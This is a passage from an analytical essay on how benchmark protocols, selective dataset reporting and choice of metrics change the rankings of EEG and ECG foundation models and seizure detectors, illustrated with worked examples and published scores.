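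Their claim that EEG-Bench inflates its scores by letting the same people appear in training and validation is doubtful. By their own description, and that of Kastrati and colleagues, nobody in the test set appears in either, so the model cannot score higher on the test by recognising people it has already seen.

The split could still legitimately raise or lower scores. On BCI IV 2a, Xiong and colleagues train on five people, validate on two and test on two. Mixing the training and validation groups would let the model learn from all seven people, which should improve its performance on new people. But validating on people the model has trained on makes it harder to tell when to stop training. The model may keep improving on them after it has begun to get worse on new people, which would lower its test score. EEG-Bench gives the lower score in seven of the table's eight comparisons. This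 doesn't prove that the split lowered the scores, because other differences also affect them, but it is hard to reconcile with the split inflating them.

The difference in training steps is also uncertain. Xiong and colleagues write that they select the final model by its validation performance, so it may not come from the last training step. Lahiri and colleagues may have worked with an earlier version of the code.

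The evidence for the interaction claim is that correcting the validation split and the window length made CBraMod's two scores on BCI IV 2a agree, while similar corrections failed for other models. But CBraMod's scores were only 4 points apart before the corrections, the smallest discrepancy in the table. Other models may respond more strongly to the head or the normalisation, which the corrections didn't change. Demonstrating an interaction would require changing two factors separately and then together for the same model, and finding that the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. Lahiri and colleagues don't publish scores for such a test.

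It is also unclear how well the *PRISM* table represents the benchmarks it names. The *EEG-Bench* paper reports only clinical tasks and includes only one of these four models, LaBraM. Lahiri and colleagues presumably produced the motor imagery scores by running the EEG-Bench code themselves. For EEG-FM-Bench, the table puts LaBraM 5 points ahead of REVE on BCI IV 2a, but two versions of Xiong and colleagues' paper put REVE ahead after fine-tuning on that dataset alone, by 4 points in one and 10 in the other.

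The head may explain some of this. EEG-FM-Bench uses average pooling by default. PRISM scored 0.389 with average pooling in its builders' own tests, but its EEG-FM-Bench score in the table is 0.51. Lahiri and colleagues don't say which head each model received. If PRISM had an MLP that took its outputs separately and the other models had average pooling, that difference could account for all of PRISM's 13-point lead over LaBraM.

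The comparison is good evidence that a ranking can depend on the protocol, since one team obtained both sets of scores for the same four models. It doesn't show which of the differences between the protocols changed the ranking.

### One protocol for all, or each model at its best

To avoid such reversals in ranking, some researchers would put every model through identical steps, while others would let each model use the settings that suit it.

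The best argument for a shared protocol is that it takes discretion away from people with a stake in the result. Builders have less reason to tune a competitor's model than their own, and the comparison of LUNA and LaBraM shows that three learning rates are enough to create a 5-point lead where there was none. If every model goes through the same steps, nobody can gain an advantage by tuning one more than the others. Other teams can also repeat the test easily, and a model that does well without special treatment is more useful to a clinic that has no specialist to tune it.

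However, a shared protocol requires choosing a window and a head, and any choice will fit some models better than others. Average pooling lowered CBraMod's score on BCI IV 2a by 11.5 points. A laboratory building a motor imagery device would use the larger head, so a ranking based on average pooling could lead it to choose the wrong model. Some builders, including REVE's, also design the architecture and the fine-tuning recipe together, so testing one without the other does not evaluate the method they proposed.

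Jeon and colleagues used a shared protocol but recommend treating its scores as lower bounds. A score of 0.60 means that the model can reach at least 0.60, and perhaps more with better settings. This reading is sensible, but lower bounds don't establish which model is better. If model A scores 0.60 and model B scores 0.57, B may still be better once both are tuned.

The same caution applies to comparisons with simple baselines. Fine-tuned CBraMod scored 0.351 on BCI IV 2a under the shared protocol, far below band power at 0.48 to 0.49. A better learning rate raised its score to 0.440 in a single run, and a larger head raised it to 0.470 in the other benchmark. Both scores are still below band power, but neither team reports combining the two changes, so it is still unclear whether CBraMod can match band power on this dataset.

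A compromise is to give every model the same search instead of the same settings. Xiong and colleagues come close to this, although Lahiri and colleagues describe the Xiong protocol as fixed. The search starts from the learning rate in each model's published code and covers learning rates and the width of the head. CBraMod gets its own value for weight decay, which discourages large weights, and EEGPT gets its own learning-rate schedule. This approach largely removes the concern about unequal tuning effort. It reduces the concern that shared settings suit some models better than others only for the settings searched, which did not include average pooling.

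Tuning models equally also requires enough validation data to choose good settings. On APAVA, picking a learning rate on validation data lowered LaBraM's test score by 1.9 points. The more settings a team tries on a small dataset, the more likely it is to pick one that scored well by chance, and model builders most often recommend pre-trained models for small datasets.

The better approach depends partly on the claim. A hospital choosing between finished models wants to know how well each can perform with the effort its staff can put in, so it should allow different heads and learning rates. For a claim about a method, equal treatment matters more than the highest possible score, because tuning can also make the second premise false.

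Neither approach protects against errors in the code, and errors in a shared benchmark affect everyone who relies on it. Both versions of the *EEG-FM-Bench* paper report a test on TUEV with frozen models, average pooling and joint training on all 14 datasets. In one version, CSBrain, a 2025 EEG model, scores 50.1% and EEGPT 49.8%. In the other, CSBrain scores 38.6% and EEGPT 63.1%. The gap between the two models is 0.3 points in one version and 24.5 in the other, under nominally the same protocol, so anyone citing a benchmark needs to record which version produced the score.

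## Reporting results on only some datasets

A team can test two models on the same recordings, tune both with equal care and still mislead readers by publishing only some of the results. The fictitious model A beat model B on all four datasets in the table, but the team may have left out a fifth on which B won. The four published scores would still be accurate, but they would no longer represent the intended use, so the third premise would not hold.

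### Why a dataset may be missing

Selective reporting means publishing results on some datasets, tasks or metrics and leaving out others after seeing the results. A dataset can also be missing for reasons that have nothing to do with the scores:

| Why the dataset is missing | Did the scores influence the choice? | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | Yes | Very little, unless the unpublished results come out |
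| The team fixed its scope in advance | No | A dated plan, if there is one |
| The model cannot take the input | No | The electrodes and recording length the model needs |
| The team copied the list from earlier papers | No | Those papers |

Benchmark teams may also drop a result because of corpus overlap.

Dau, Bagnall and colleagues maintain a large public collection of datasets for classifying time series. In *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), they write that an outsider can hardly ever tell a fair selection of datasets from a biased one, and they quote a paper that used 22 of theirs without explaining the choice. For several years, they asked users to pledge informally to test on every dataset, but some still published results on only a few.

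When a paper reports results on only some datasets, it helps to give a reason that readers can check. Dau and colleagues approve of a team that chose 17 datasets because its algorithm was slow and those datasets were small. They reject lack of space as an excuse, since one scatter plot can show results for any number of datasets.

Selective reporting can happen without any intent to deceive. A team whose model does badly on one dataset may suspect a preprocessing error, set the dataset aside and never return to it. The team would not have suspected an error if the model had done well.

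### How easily a clean sweep turns up

Suppose models A and B are equally good, and the winner on each dataset is decided by a coin toss. A's builders test both on ten independent datasets and want to publish four wins. The ten tosses have 1,024 possible outcomes, and A wins three or fewer times in 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 of them. In the other 848, or 83%, A's builders can find four datasets on which their model won. If they had named the four datasets beforehand, the chance of A winning on all of them would have been 1 in 16, or about 6%.

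In 672 of the 1,024 outcomes, A wins between four and six times, so B's builders could also pick four datasets from the same ten tests and report that B won on all of them. Even if A is the worse model and has only a 30% chance of winning on each dataset, its builders can find four wins 35% of the time, compared with 0.8% if they name the four datasets before testing.

Results on real datasets are often correlated. For example, a model that does well on one sleep dataset will probably do well on another. The next table shows how this correlation changes the chances for two equally good models.

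| The ten datasets | A's builders can find four wins | A wins on four datasets named in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 6% |
| Five pairs, with the same winner within each pair | 81% | 6% to 25%, depending on which four |
| The same winner on all ten | 50% | 50% |

When results on different datasets are correlated, selective reporting is harder because there are fewer independent results to choose from. But correlation also makes wins on every dataset weaker evidence, even if all results are reported, because four wins may amount to only one or two independent ones. The four PTB-XL label sets are an example. Two of them, SUPER and SUB, use the same 21,388 recordings, so a model that wins on both has not passed two separate tests.

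### Experiments with chosen datasets

Treating each dataset as a coin toss ignores how large each win is. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, assume instead that the new model's lead on each dataset varies around a true average of zero. If the model's builders publish the best third of their results, the average published lead will be around one standard deviation, however many datasets they test. But the average lead needed to pass an ordinary significance test shrinks as the number of published datasets grows, from about 0.8 standard deviations for four to 0.5 for ten. Publishing ten results out of 30 therefore makes a false claim easier to support than publishing four out of 12.

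They also tried this on 66 real datasets, on which gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees, beats simple logistic regression on average. They made logistic regression look significantly better (p = 0.0026) by choosing the five datasets that most favoured it. They then compared these five with five drawn at random, repeating the draw 1,000 times. The comparison exposed the selection in 959 of the draws.

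In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) took 13 forecasting models and searched for the set of common benchmark datasets on which each model ranked highest.

| Datasets reported | Models that could be shown as best | Models that could be shown in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | – | 77% |

With the right choice of four datasets, a number described as typical of the field, six of the 13 models could appear to be the best. One of these, Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet could still rank first overall on five chosen datasets. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of wrongly naming a model as best by about 40%.

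These percentages measure what researchers could achieve by selecting datasets, not how often they do so. Roque and colleagues also use "cherry-picking" for any small, unrepresentative selection, including a random one, so their results also apply to honest teams that test on few datasets.

Dau and colleagues showed that reporting results on only some datasets can make a useless idea look good. They classified each series by finding the most similar one in the training data, then repeated this after deleting the first quarter of every series. In a mock report on 20 datasets, the shortened series gave fewer errors on all 20. On the full archive of 85 datasets, deleting the first quarter reduced the error rate by at least one percentage point on only 19. The mock report consisted of those 19 datasets and one with a smaller gain. The losses were often larger than the gains, and on one dataset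 the error rate rose by 23 points.

None of these experiments tested foundation models for medical signals. But three of the 20 datasets in the mock report contain ECGs, and the deletion reduced the error rate on those by 1.0 to 2.6 points.

### Evidence from ECG and EEG papers

A selective report of Berger and colleagues' ECG results could have favored either MERL or D-BETA. With all the labels, MERL beat D-BETA by at most 3 points on PTB-XL SUPER, SUB and FORM and on EchoNext, while D-BETA beat MERL by about 3 to 8 points on PTB-XL RHYTHM, CPSC2018 and CSN. Berger and colleagues published all seven comparisons, but a supporter of MERL could have reported only the first four, and a supporter of D-BETA only the last three. Either report would have contained only accurate scores and shown the favored model winning every comparison.

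Choosing among the labels of one dataset can have the same effect. In PTB-XL, D-BETA has an AUROC of 0.897 for inferior myocardial infarction, a type of heart attack, compared with 0.837 for MERL. For a thickened left ventricle, MERL leads by 0.930 to 0.859. Berger and colleagues want researchers in the field to agree on a core set of clinically important labels, partly so that they can't highlight whichever ones suit them.

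Papers on predicting seizures from EEG often leave out patients. Many use the CHB-MIT dataset, which has 23 patients and 198 recorded seizures, according to *Epileptic seizure detection using CHB-MIT dataset*. *An effective fusion model for seizure prediction* reports results for 13 patients. It excludes anyone with more than ten seizures, both because prediction is less meaningful when seizures are close together and to match earlier experiments. *An Epileptic Seizure Prediction Method Based on CBAM-3D CNN-LSTM Model* covers 11 patients, chosen because they had between three and ten seizures.

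Both papers state their rules for choosing patients, which depend on seizure counts and not on scores, so neither is evidence of selective reporting. But the choice of patients can matter as much as the choice of model. *Epileptic prediction using spatiotemporal information combined with optimal features strategy on EEG* reports an average accuracy of 95.9%. Accuracy is above 99% for eight named patients and below 90% for three. Reporting only those eight would raise the average by more than 3 points, about as much as model A's lead over B.

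Even a rule based on seizure counts can favour a model. The three patients with the lowest accuracy had only three to five seizures each, so requiring at least six would have excluded all of them. Another method also had difficulty with one of the three, patient 14. *A ResNet-LSTM hybrid model for predicting epileptic seizures using a pretrained model* lists an earlier result for that method, with a sensitivity (the share of cases it caught) of 56% for patient 14 and at most 66% for patients 2 and 9. A team that knows this literature could guess, before running its model, which patients to leave out.

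These examples show that reporting only some datasets could change which model ranks first in ECG and EEG papers. Measuring how often this happens would require a record of the tests each team ran but did not publish.

### Empty cells and missing models

Missing results also distort averages when the omission is unintentional. In the table for models A and B, A averages 72.75 over the four datasets and B averages 69.75. Suppose B can't process the electrode layout of the motor imagery dataset, the hardest of the four, so its cell there is empty. Leaving out that dataset raises B's average to 74, above A's 72.75, even though A scores higher on every dataset they share.

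Ranks avoid the problem that some tasks have lower scores than others, but they can still mislead when models run on different numbers of tasks. In EEG-Arena, Chen and colleagues average each model's ranks over the tasks on which it has a valid result, and count its top-five finishes. A model that finished in the top five on 12 of 30 tasks would have a higher count than one that did so on nine of 15, even though the second succeeded on 60% of its tasks and the first on 40%.

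SleepEEGNet had the most top-five finishes on bipolar channels partly because it ran on more tasks. A top-five finish is also easier on a task that few models can run on. If only six models can process a recording, only one of them misses the top five.

Comparing two models only on the tasks they share removes this distortion. On the three datasets that A and B share, A leads by 77 to 74. With 55 models, however, there may be few tasks that all of them can run. Chen and colleagues instead show why each score is missing, using a dash for an unsupported input and an "E" for corpus overlap. A clinic whose equipment records only bipolar channels can also use a dash to rule out a model.

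Sometimes a whole model is missing from a benchmark because teams can test only released checkpoints. The top model is therefore only the best of those. Chen and colleagues chose models partly for their public availability and partly for how well known and often cited they were. Their 30 foundation models include several versions of BIOT, LUNA and REVE, so they represent fewer than 30 different designs.

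If a model is unreleased, readers have only the scores its builders chose to publish. Komiyama and Maehara's check requires running the model on randomly chosen datasets, which only its builders can do.

### What the standard ECG tasks leave out

If every team reports the same few datasets, no team can choose only those on which its model does best, but the shared datasets may cover only a small part of what the models are for. Of the 28 ECG papers that Berger and colleagues surveyed, 23 report results on PTB-XL, 15 on CPSC2018 and 11 on CSN or its component datasets. At least one of the three is used in 25 papers, and three papers test on PTB-XL alone. All three datasets focus on arrhythmias and the shape of the waves. Hospitals hold many labelled ECGs, but teams have had few alternatives because patient privacy limits what hospitals can share.

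Researchers have also trained ECG models to detect conditions that doctors can't readily see in the trace. Berger and colleagues tested models on several tasks of this kind in the February 2026 version of their paper. The first three rows below come from EchoNext, the next two concern pressures that doctors measured with a catheter in the right side of the heart, and the last is a forecast. The scores are AUROCs for frozen models.

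| Task | Untrained | CLOCS | MERL | D-BETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any moderate or severe structural disease | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Weak pumping by the left ventricle | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Leaking tricuspid valve | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Pulmonary capillary wedge pressure | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Pulmonary artery pressure | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Heart failure within a year | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

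The methods score much closer together on structural disease than on the standard datasets, except for CLOCS, which comes last in every row. The best method leads the untrained network by at most 5 points here, compared with 4 to 22 on the standard label sets in the same version of the paper. A reader who saw only the standard results would expect pre-training to help much more with structural disease than it does.

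The two leading methods also change order. D-BETA is well ahead of MERL on heart rhythm, but MERL is slightly ahead on all six tasks in this table. So a hospital that wants to screen for valve disease would learn little from a ranking based on arrhythmias.

The heart failure dataset has 913,420 ECGs from 82,244 patients, so the 5-point gain from MERL's pre-training is unlikely to be luck. The pressure dataset has only 9,226 ECGs, and Berger and colleagues consider the differences there to be within sampling noise. Both datasets are private and come from Massachusetts General Hospital, where some of the researchers work, so the results are hard for others to repeat.

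Berger and colleagues argue that these outcomes can be good tests even if an ECG doesn't contain enough information to predict them reliably, because many influential machine learning benchmarks have led to better models while scores on them remained far from perfect. An imperfect prediction of heart failure can also be useful to a doctor.

EEG papers also have a standard set of datasets. *BrainCodes* (2026), which introduces a small EEG model, lists seven used across the literature, including TUAB, the sleep dataset ISRUC and BCI IV 2a. They cover more kinds of task than the ECG collections, but some no longer separate models well. *NeuralBench* (2026), a benchmark of 94 datasets, describes TUAB as close to saturation, meaning there is little room left for improvement.

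Whether EEG foundation models seem worthwhile can also depend on which tasks a paper includes. *A Multi-dimensional Framework for Evaluating Generalization in EEG Foundation Models* (Kommineni, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared LaBraM, CSBrain and CBraMod with supervised models on six datasets. The foundation models were consistently better at sleep staging and mental health classification, which use long stretches of EEG. On brain–computer interface tasks with short windows, much smaller supervised models did about as well.

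### The case for a shared set

Papers can be compared only if they report results on shared datasets. *BenchECG and xECG* criticizes earlier ECG papers for using narrow and inconsistent selections of datasets. If every team chose the tasks closest to its own clinical purpose, many pairs of models would have no dataset in common. A standard set also makes selective reporting easier to notice. When nearly every ECG paper reports results on PTB-XL, readers can ask why a new one does not.

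This is a good reason to keep the standard datasets, but it doesn't make them representative. Mistakes in them also spread to the studies that use them. *MS-ECG-FM* reports an error in the PTB-XL SUB files that most earlier work had used. Three of the 23 diagnoses were in a different order in the training file than in the validation and test files, so the code scored predictions for one diagnosis against the labels of another. Correcting the order raised the scores of every method the paper tested.

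An error that affects every model may leave their order unchanged if one team reruns them all, as *MS-ECG-FM* did. The error matters more when a team copies old scores. If the mix-up had lowered the AUROC of those three diagnoses from 0.9 to 0.5, macro-AUROC would have fallen by about 5 points. A new model tested on the corrected files could then score 5 points higher than an older one without being any better.

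Larger benchmarks can keep the standard datasets and add others. *NeuralBench* covers 36 EEG tasks, but most of them rely on a single main dataset, so a good score may not carry over to another dataset for the same task. A larger benchmark also gives teams more freedom to choose which results to present for their own model, and a team that quotes ten results out of 94 has far more of it than one that quotes four out of seven. The extra datasets therefore protect readers only if papers report all the results.

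## How the choice of metric changes the winner

In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) scored EEGNet and a seizure detector called EventNet on Siena, a public set of EEG recordings from 14 people with epilepsy. EEGNet wins by 0.51 to 0.46 if the score counts whole seizures, but loses by 0.30 to 0.41 if it counts seconds, even though both pairs of scores come from the same outputs. Two teams could therefore test the same models fairly, report every dataset and still name different winners by using different metrics.

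The third premise requires both the datasets and the metric to represent the intended use. Whether the metric does depends on which mistakes matter to the user and how common the condition is.

### What each metric measures

Testing a model that answers yes or no produces four counts: true positives (TP, cases it catches), false negatives (FN, cases it misses), false positives (FP, false alarms) and true negatives (TN, healthy recordings it clears). Common metrics combine these counts in different ways.

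| Metric | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of the cases does the model catch? |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | What share of the healthy recordings does it clear? |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of its alarms are right? |
| F1 | 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) | Are precision and sensitivity both high? |
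| Balanced accuracy (two classes) | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | How well does it do if both groups count equally? |
| AUROC | Area under the curve of sensitivity against 1 − specificity | How often does a case score higher than a healthy recording? |
| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against sensitivity | How precise are its alarms, averaged over levels of sensitivity? |

Most models output a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. The first five metrics describe performance at one threshold. AUROC and AUPRC summarise performance across all thresholds, so they measure how well a model ranks recordings but not how well it would work at the threshold a clinic chooses. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC equal to the share of recordings that are positive.

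### False alarms when a condition is rare

Two hypothetical models screen 10,000 ECGs for one condition. Model A has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, while Model B has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Eager model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Precision, half the ECGs positive | 89% | 98% |
| F1, half positive | 0.84 | 0.75 |
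| Precision, one in a hundred positive | 7% | 38% |
| F1, one in a hundred positive | 0.14 | 0.46 |

If 5,000 of the 10,000 ECGs are positive, the eager model catches 4,000 cases and raises 500 false alarms, so 89% of its alarms are right. If only 100 are positive, it catches 80 but also flags 10% of the 9,900 healthy recordings. That adds 990 false alarms, so about 7% of its alarms are right. The model distinguishes the two groups equally well in both settings, and its balanced accuracy stays at 0.85, above the cautious model's each time. However, the model with the higher F1 differs between the two settings.

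AUROC also doesn't depend on how common the condition is, because it is built from sensitivity, which is calculated only from the cases, and specificity, which is calculated only from the healthy recordings. An AUROC of 0.98 means that, on average, 2% of the healthy recordings score higher than a given case. With 9,900 healthy recordings, that is 198, about twice the number of cases in the collection. A model with an AUROC close to 1 could therefore raise more false alarms than true ones at a threshold low enough to catch a typical case.

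Berger and colleagues found a real example in PTB-XL involving complete left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical system that delays contraction of the left ventricle. The scores below come from the first version of their paper.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.994 | 0.855 |
| CLOCS | 0.982 | 0.642 |
| MERL | 0.999 | 0.938 |
| D-BETA | 0.999 | 0.969 |

The best and worst methods differ by less than 2 points in AUROC, so a reader could think the task is solved. They differ by 33 points in AUPRC. CLOCS is slightly worse than an untrained network by AUROC and much worse by AUPRC, though the order of the methods doesn't reverse.

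AUPRC also has a weakness, because it can't be compared between conditions that differ in how common they are. The untrained network has an AUROC of 0.79 and an AUPRC of 0.22 for a leaking tricuspid valve, and 0.71 and 0.86 for raised pressure in the pulmonary artery. The leaking valve therefore looks easier to detect by AUROC but far harder by AUPRC. This is probably because most patients who have this pressure measured with a catheter have raised pressure, whereas few patients have a badly leaking valve. For the same reason, a hospital can't expect a published AUPRC to hold for its own patients if the condition is rarer among them.

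Berger and colleagues recommend publishing both areas for each diagnosis, along with sensitivity, specificity and precision at a suitable threshold when the intended use is known. Many false alarms may be acceptable in screening to avoid missing a case, but not in a test that confirms a diagnosis before treatment.

### Averaging over diagnoses

ECG datasets often have dozens of labels, and most papers average over them. In the survey by Berger and colleagues, 25 of the 28 papers (89%) use macro-AUROC as their headline metric, and 10 (36%) give no results for individual tasks. Readers of those 10 papers can't tell whether a model with a good average performs well on the diagnosis they care about.

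A macro-average weights every label equally, however few positive cases it has. In the standard PTB-XL test set, 13 labels have fewer than ten positive cases. The next table covers PTB-XL FORM, which has 19 labels for the shape of the waves. It shows the AUROC for the three rarest labels, with the number of positive test cases in brackets, and the macro-AUROC with and without the four labels that have fewer than ten positive cases.

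| Method | Premature complexes (1) | Non-specific ST elevation (3) | T-wave abnormality (3) | All 19 labels | Without the four rare labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| CLOCS | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| MERL | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| D-BETA | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Removing the four labels reverses the order of MERL and D-BETA. It also moves the untrained network ahead of CLOCS, so whether CLOCS's pre-training appears to have helped depends on a few recordings.

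The ST elevation label is enough to explain the first reversal. MERL scores 41 points higher than D-BETA on this label, which is one of 19 averaged equally, so it raises MERL's average by 2.2 points relative to D-BETA's. MERL's overall lead is only about one point, so D-BETA would be ahead without this label. MERL's first place therefore depends on how the two models scored three ECGs.

D-BETA's AUROC of 0.99 for premature complexes is no more reliable, since only one ECG has that label. With one positive case, AUPRC is 1 divided by that case's rank, so the AUPRC of 0.13 means D-BETA must have ranked it about eighth, behind seven recordings without the label. Those seven barely lower the AUROC because so many other recordings rank below the positive case.

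The shortened average is less noisy, but it isn't proof that D-BETA is the better model. In the later version of the paper, MERL is slightly ahead on FORM. Excluding rare labels also leaves out diagnoses that doctors may particularly want help with. A test set with more of these cases would be a better solution than either average, if a team can get one.

### Counting seizures or counting seconds

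An EEG recording can last for days, and a detector has to mark when each seizure starts and ends. Researchers compare these marks with an expert's in two main ways. Sample-based scoring cuts the recording into short pieces and checks whether the detector and the expert agree on each one. Event-based scoring counts the seizures the detector found and the false alarms it raised.

Many recent studies follow SzCORE, a set of scoring rules from the Swiss university EPFL. EPFL's *SzCORE framework for validation of epileptic seizure detection algorithms* recommends using both methods. For sample-based scoring, it uses one-second pieces and labels a piece as seizure if a seizure covers at least half of it. Event-based scoring has more rules:

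| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Any overlap between an alarm and a seizure counts as a detection | Favours sensitivity |
| An alarm up to 30 seconds before a seizure or 60 seconds after it also counts | Experts disagree about exact start and end times |
| Events less than 90 seconds apart become one event | Seizures rarely follow one another so quickly |
| Events longer than five minutes become several events of at most five minutes | Seizures this long are rare and have a separate medical name, status epilepticus |

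If a detector marks only five seconds of a one-minute seizure, event-based scoring counts the whole seizure as detected, while sample-based sensitivity is 8%. Event-based scoring suits someone who needs to know whether a seizure happened. A doctor who wants to know how many minutes a newborn spent in seizure, which predicts later development, needs a measure closer to sample-based sensitivity.

Sample-based scoring also gives long seizures more weight. *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events* (2017) gives the example of a recording with one seizure of 1,000 seconds and two of ten seconds. A detector that finds only the long seizure has a sensitivity of 98% when scored by seconds, but 33% when scored by seizures. One that finds only the two short seizures scores 2% by seconds and 67% by seizures. SzCORE's five-minute rule removes this reversal in ranking because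 it splits the long seizure into four events. The first detector then catches four of the six events, and the second catches two.

The five-minute rule also penalises detectors that mark too much of a recording as seizure. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* that if any overlap counts, a detector that marks the whole recording as one seizure has perfect sensitivity and perhaps a single false alarm. SzCORE would split a day-long detection into 288 five-minute events, nearly all of them false. In the challenge that EPFL researchers ran under these rules, an algorithm called STORM caught 99% of seizures with 290 false alarms a day, about as many as a detector would produce by marking the whole day as seizure.

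On Siena, EEGNet found 31 of the 47 seizures and EventNet found 26, and each raised about seven false alarms a day, so EEGNet wins when scored by events. EventNet wins when scored by seconds, so its marks must match the timing of the experts' marks more closely. This is plausible because EventNet predicts the centre and duration of each seizure, while EEGNet classifies short windows one at a time. The reversal is not typical. On the seizure recordings from Temple University Hospital, the four detectors that Mohammadi and Zarei tested rank in the same order under both methods.

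Neither F1 score measures how quickly an alarm comes. Mohammadi and Zarei made small changes to the signal to hide seizures from SeizureTransformer, and its median delay on the seizures it still caught rose from 9 to 71 seconds. Those late detections still counted in full under event-based scoring. A convulsive seizure that lasts five minutes is an emergency, so a minute's delay could matter a great deal to the patient.

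EPFL doesn't use specificity. Event-based scoring has no true negatives, because non-seizures can't be counted as events. Sample-based scoring has so many that specificity is almost always high. Ten one-minute false alarms a day would frustrate a nurse, but they take up only 10 of 1,440 minutes, so specificity is still 99.3%.

### Averaging over patients

After counting detections and false alarms, a team can pool the counts from all patients or score each patient separately and average the scores. Suppose one patient has 18 seizures and two others have one each, and a detector catches all 18 but misses the other two. Its pooled sensitivity is 90%, but its average over patients is 33%. The pooled figure estimates the share of all seizures the detector will catch, while the average estimates the share it will catch in the next patient. *szcore-evaluation*, the software that scored the challenge,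 offers both methods and averages over patients by default. Mohammadi and Zarei pool their counts and warn that this makes their scores incomparable with the challenge's.

Teams that agree to average over patients still have other choices to make, as the challenge's results show. The challenge scored 28 algorithms on private recordings from 65 patients, and SeizureTransformer won. The first report, *SzCORE as a benchmark* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025), gives the winner an F1 of 43%, with a sensitivity of 37% and a precision of 45%. The revised paper, *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, gives a top F1 of 32%, with the same sensitivity but a precision of 29%.

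The revised paper averages results across patients differently from the first report. If an algorithm raises no alarm for a patient, its precision for that patient is zero divided by zero. The revised paper counts this as zero. The first report seems to have left such patients out, since its results table has a blank instead of a zero for the precision and F1 of an algorithm that never detected anything. The rules for matching alarms to seizures did not change, since that would have altered sensitivity or the number of false alarms per day, and both are the same in the two versions.

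The F1 scores in the first report also suggest that some patients are missing from some of the averages. If the averages for F1, sensitivity and precision all covered the same patients, the average F1 couldn't be higher than the F1 calculated from average sensitivity and average precision. For SeizureTransformer, that calculation gives 41%, but the report lists an average F1 of 43%.

The two precision figures give an estimate of how many patients were missing. If precision averaged 45% over the patients with at least one alarm and 29% over all 65, about 42 patients had an alarm. SeizureTransformer raised no alarm for the other 23 or so, although every patient in the dataset had at least one seizure.

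The F1 calculation seems to have changed too. Dan and colleagues originally calculated F1 for each patient and averaged the results. The revised 32% matches, within rounding, the F1 calculated from average sensitivity and average precision. If they had kept the old method and only added zeros for the silent patients, the top score would have been about 28%.

The new averaging affected some algorithms much more than others. The revised paper lists new scores for the open-source ones, including these six.

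| Algorithm | False alarms per day | F1, first report | F1, revised paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | 1 | 43% | 32% |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 14 | 31% | 30% |
| zhu-transformer | 24 | 20% | 19% |
| SeizUnet | 4 | 19% | 11% |
| EventNet | 20 | 14% | 14% |
| Channel-adaptive | 1 | 14% | 7% |

With the same algorithms and recordings, the change in scoring lowers the results of the algorithms that seldom raise alarms by 7 to 11 points, and those of the others by at most one. SeizureTransformer still wins, but its lead over DeepSOZ-HEM shrinks from 12 points to 2, and SeizUnet drops behind EventNet.

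The revised treatment of silent patients is easier to defend, because leaving them out rewards a detector for failing completely on difficult patients. Setting precision to zero, even though the detector raised no false alarms, agrees with the formula F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which gives zero when a detector misses every seizure and raises no alarm. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that analyse EEG, also gives an F1 of zero to a model that never detects a seizure.

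Ranking the algorithms for each patient and averaging the ranks produces yet another winner. In the revised paper, HySEIZa v1 comes first by this method and SeizureTransformer ninth, though the paper classes the difference between them as negligible. SeizureTransformer may have fallen because it detected no seizures in some patients, and for each of those patients it can at best tie for last place.

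### The case for one headline number

A field may still want to agree on one metric, even though many are defensible. Kljajic and colleagues note that papers on seizures in newborns use such varied metrics that researchers can claim a new method is the best on whichever ones suit it. If everyone must report the same metric first, chosen before the results are known, nobody can do that. A challenge also needs a way to pick a winner, and readers given four or five columns of scores for 28 algorithms will mostly look at one column anyway.

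The number should at least reflect false alarms as well as missed cases. AUROC is the most common metric in the newborn studies and often the only one. Kljajic and colleagues tested alternatives on simulated expert markings in which they controlled the errors and the share of seizure time. They prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

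The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect model and about 0 for guessing. When one ECG in a hundred is positive, the eager model from the earlier example scores 0.23 and the cautious one 0.47. When half are positive, the eager model wins by 0.70 to 0.64. MCC therefore reflects the many false alarms that balanced accuracy misses, but the winner still depends on how common the condition is. Kljajic and colleagues recommend publishing a score like MCC alongside sensitivity, specificity, precision and the share of negative answers that are right, because two models with equal MCCs can make different mistakes.

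A single number also sets a price on each kind of mistake, usually without saying so. A 2020 seizure detection challenge made its price explicit. Shah, in *Validation of Temporal Scoring Metrics for Automatic Seizure Detection*, gives the formula:

score = sensitivity − 2.5 × false alarms per day − 7.5 × channels used / 19

One false alarm a day cancels 2.5 percentage points of sensitivity. The organisers wanted few false alarms, and they added the penalty for channels to encourage cheap sensors with few electrodes. They expected a typical entry to have a sensitivity of about 40% and ten false alarms a day, which would score 7.5 with all 19 channels.

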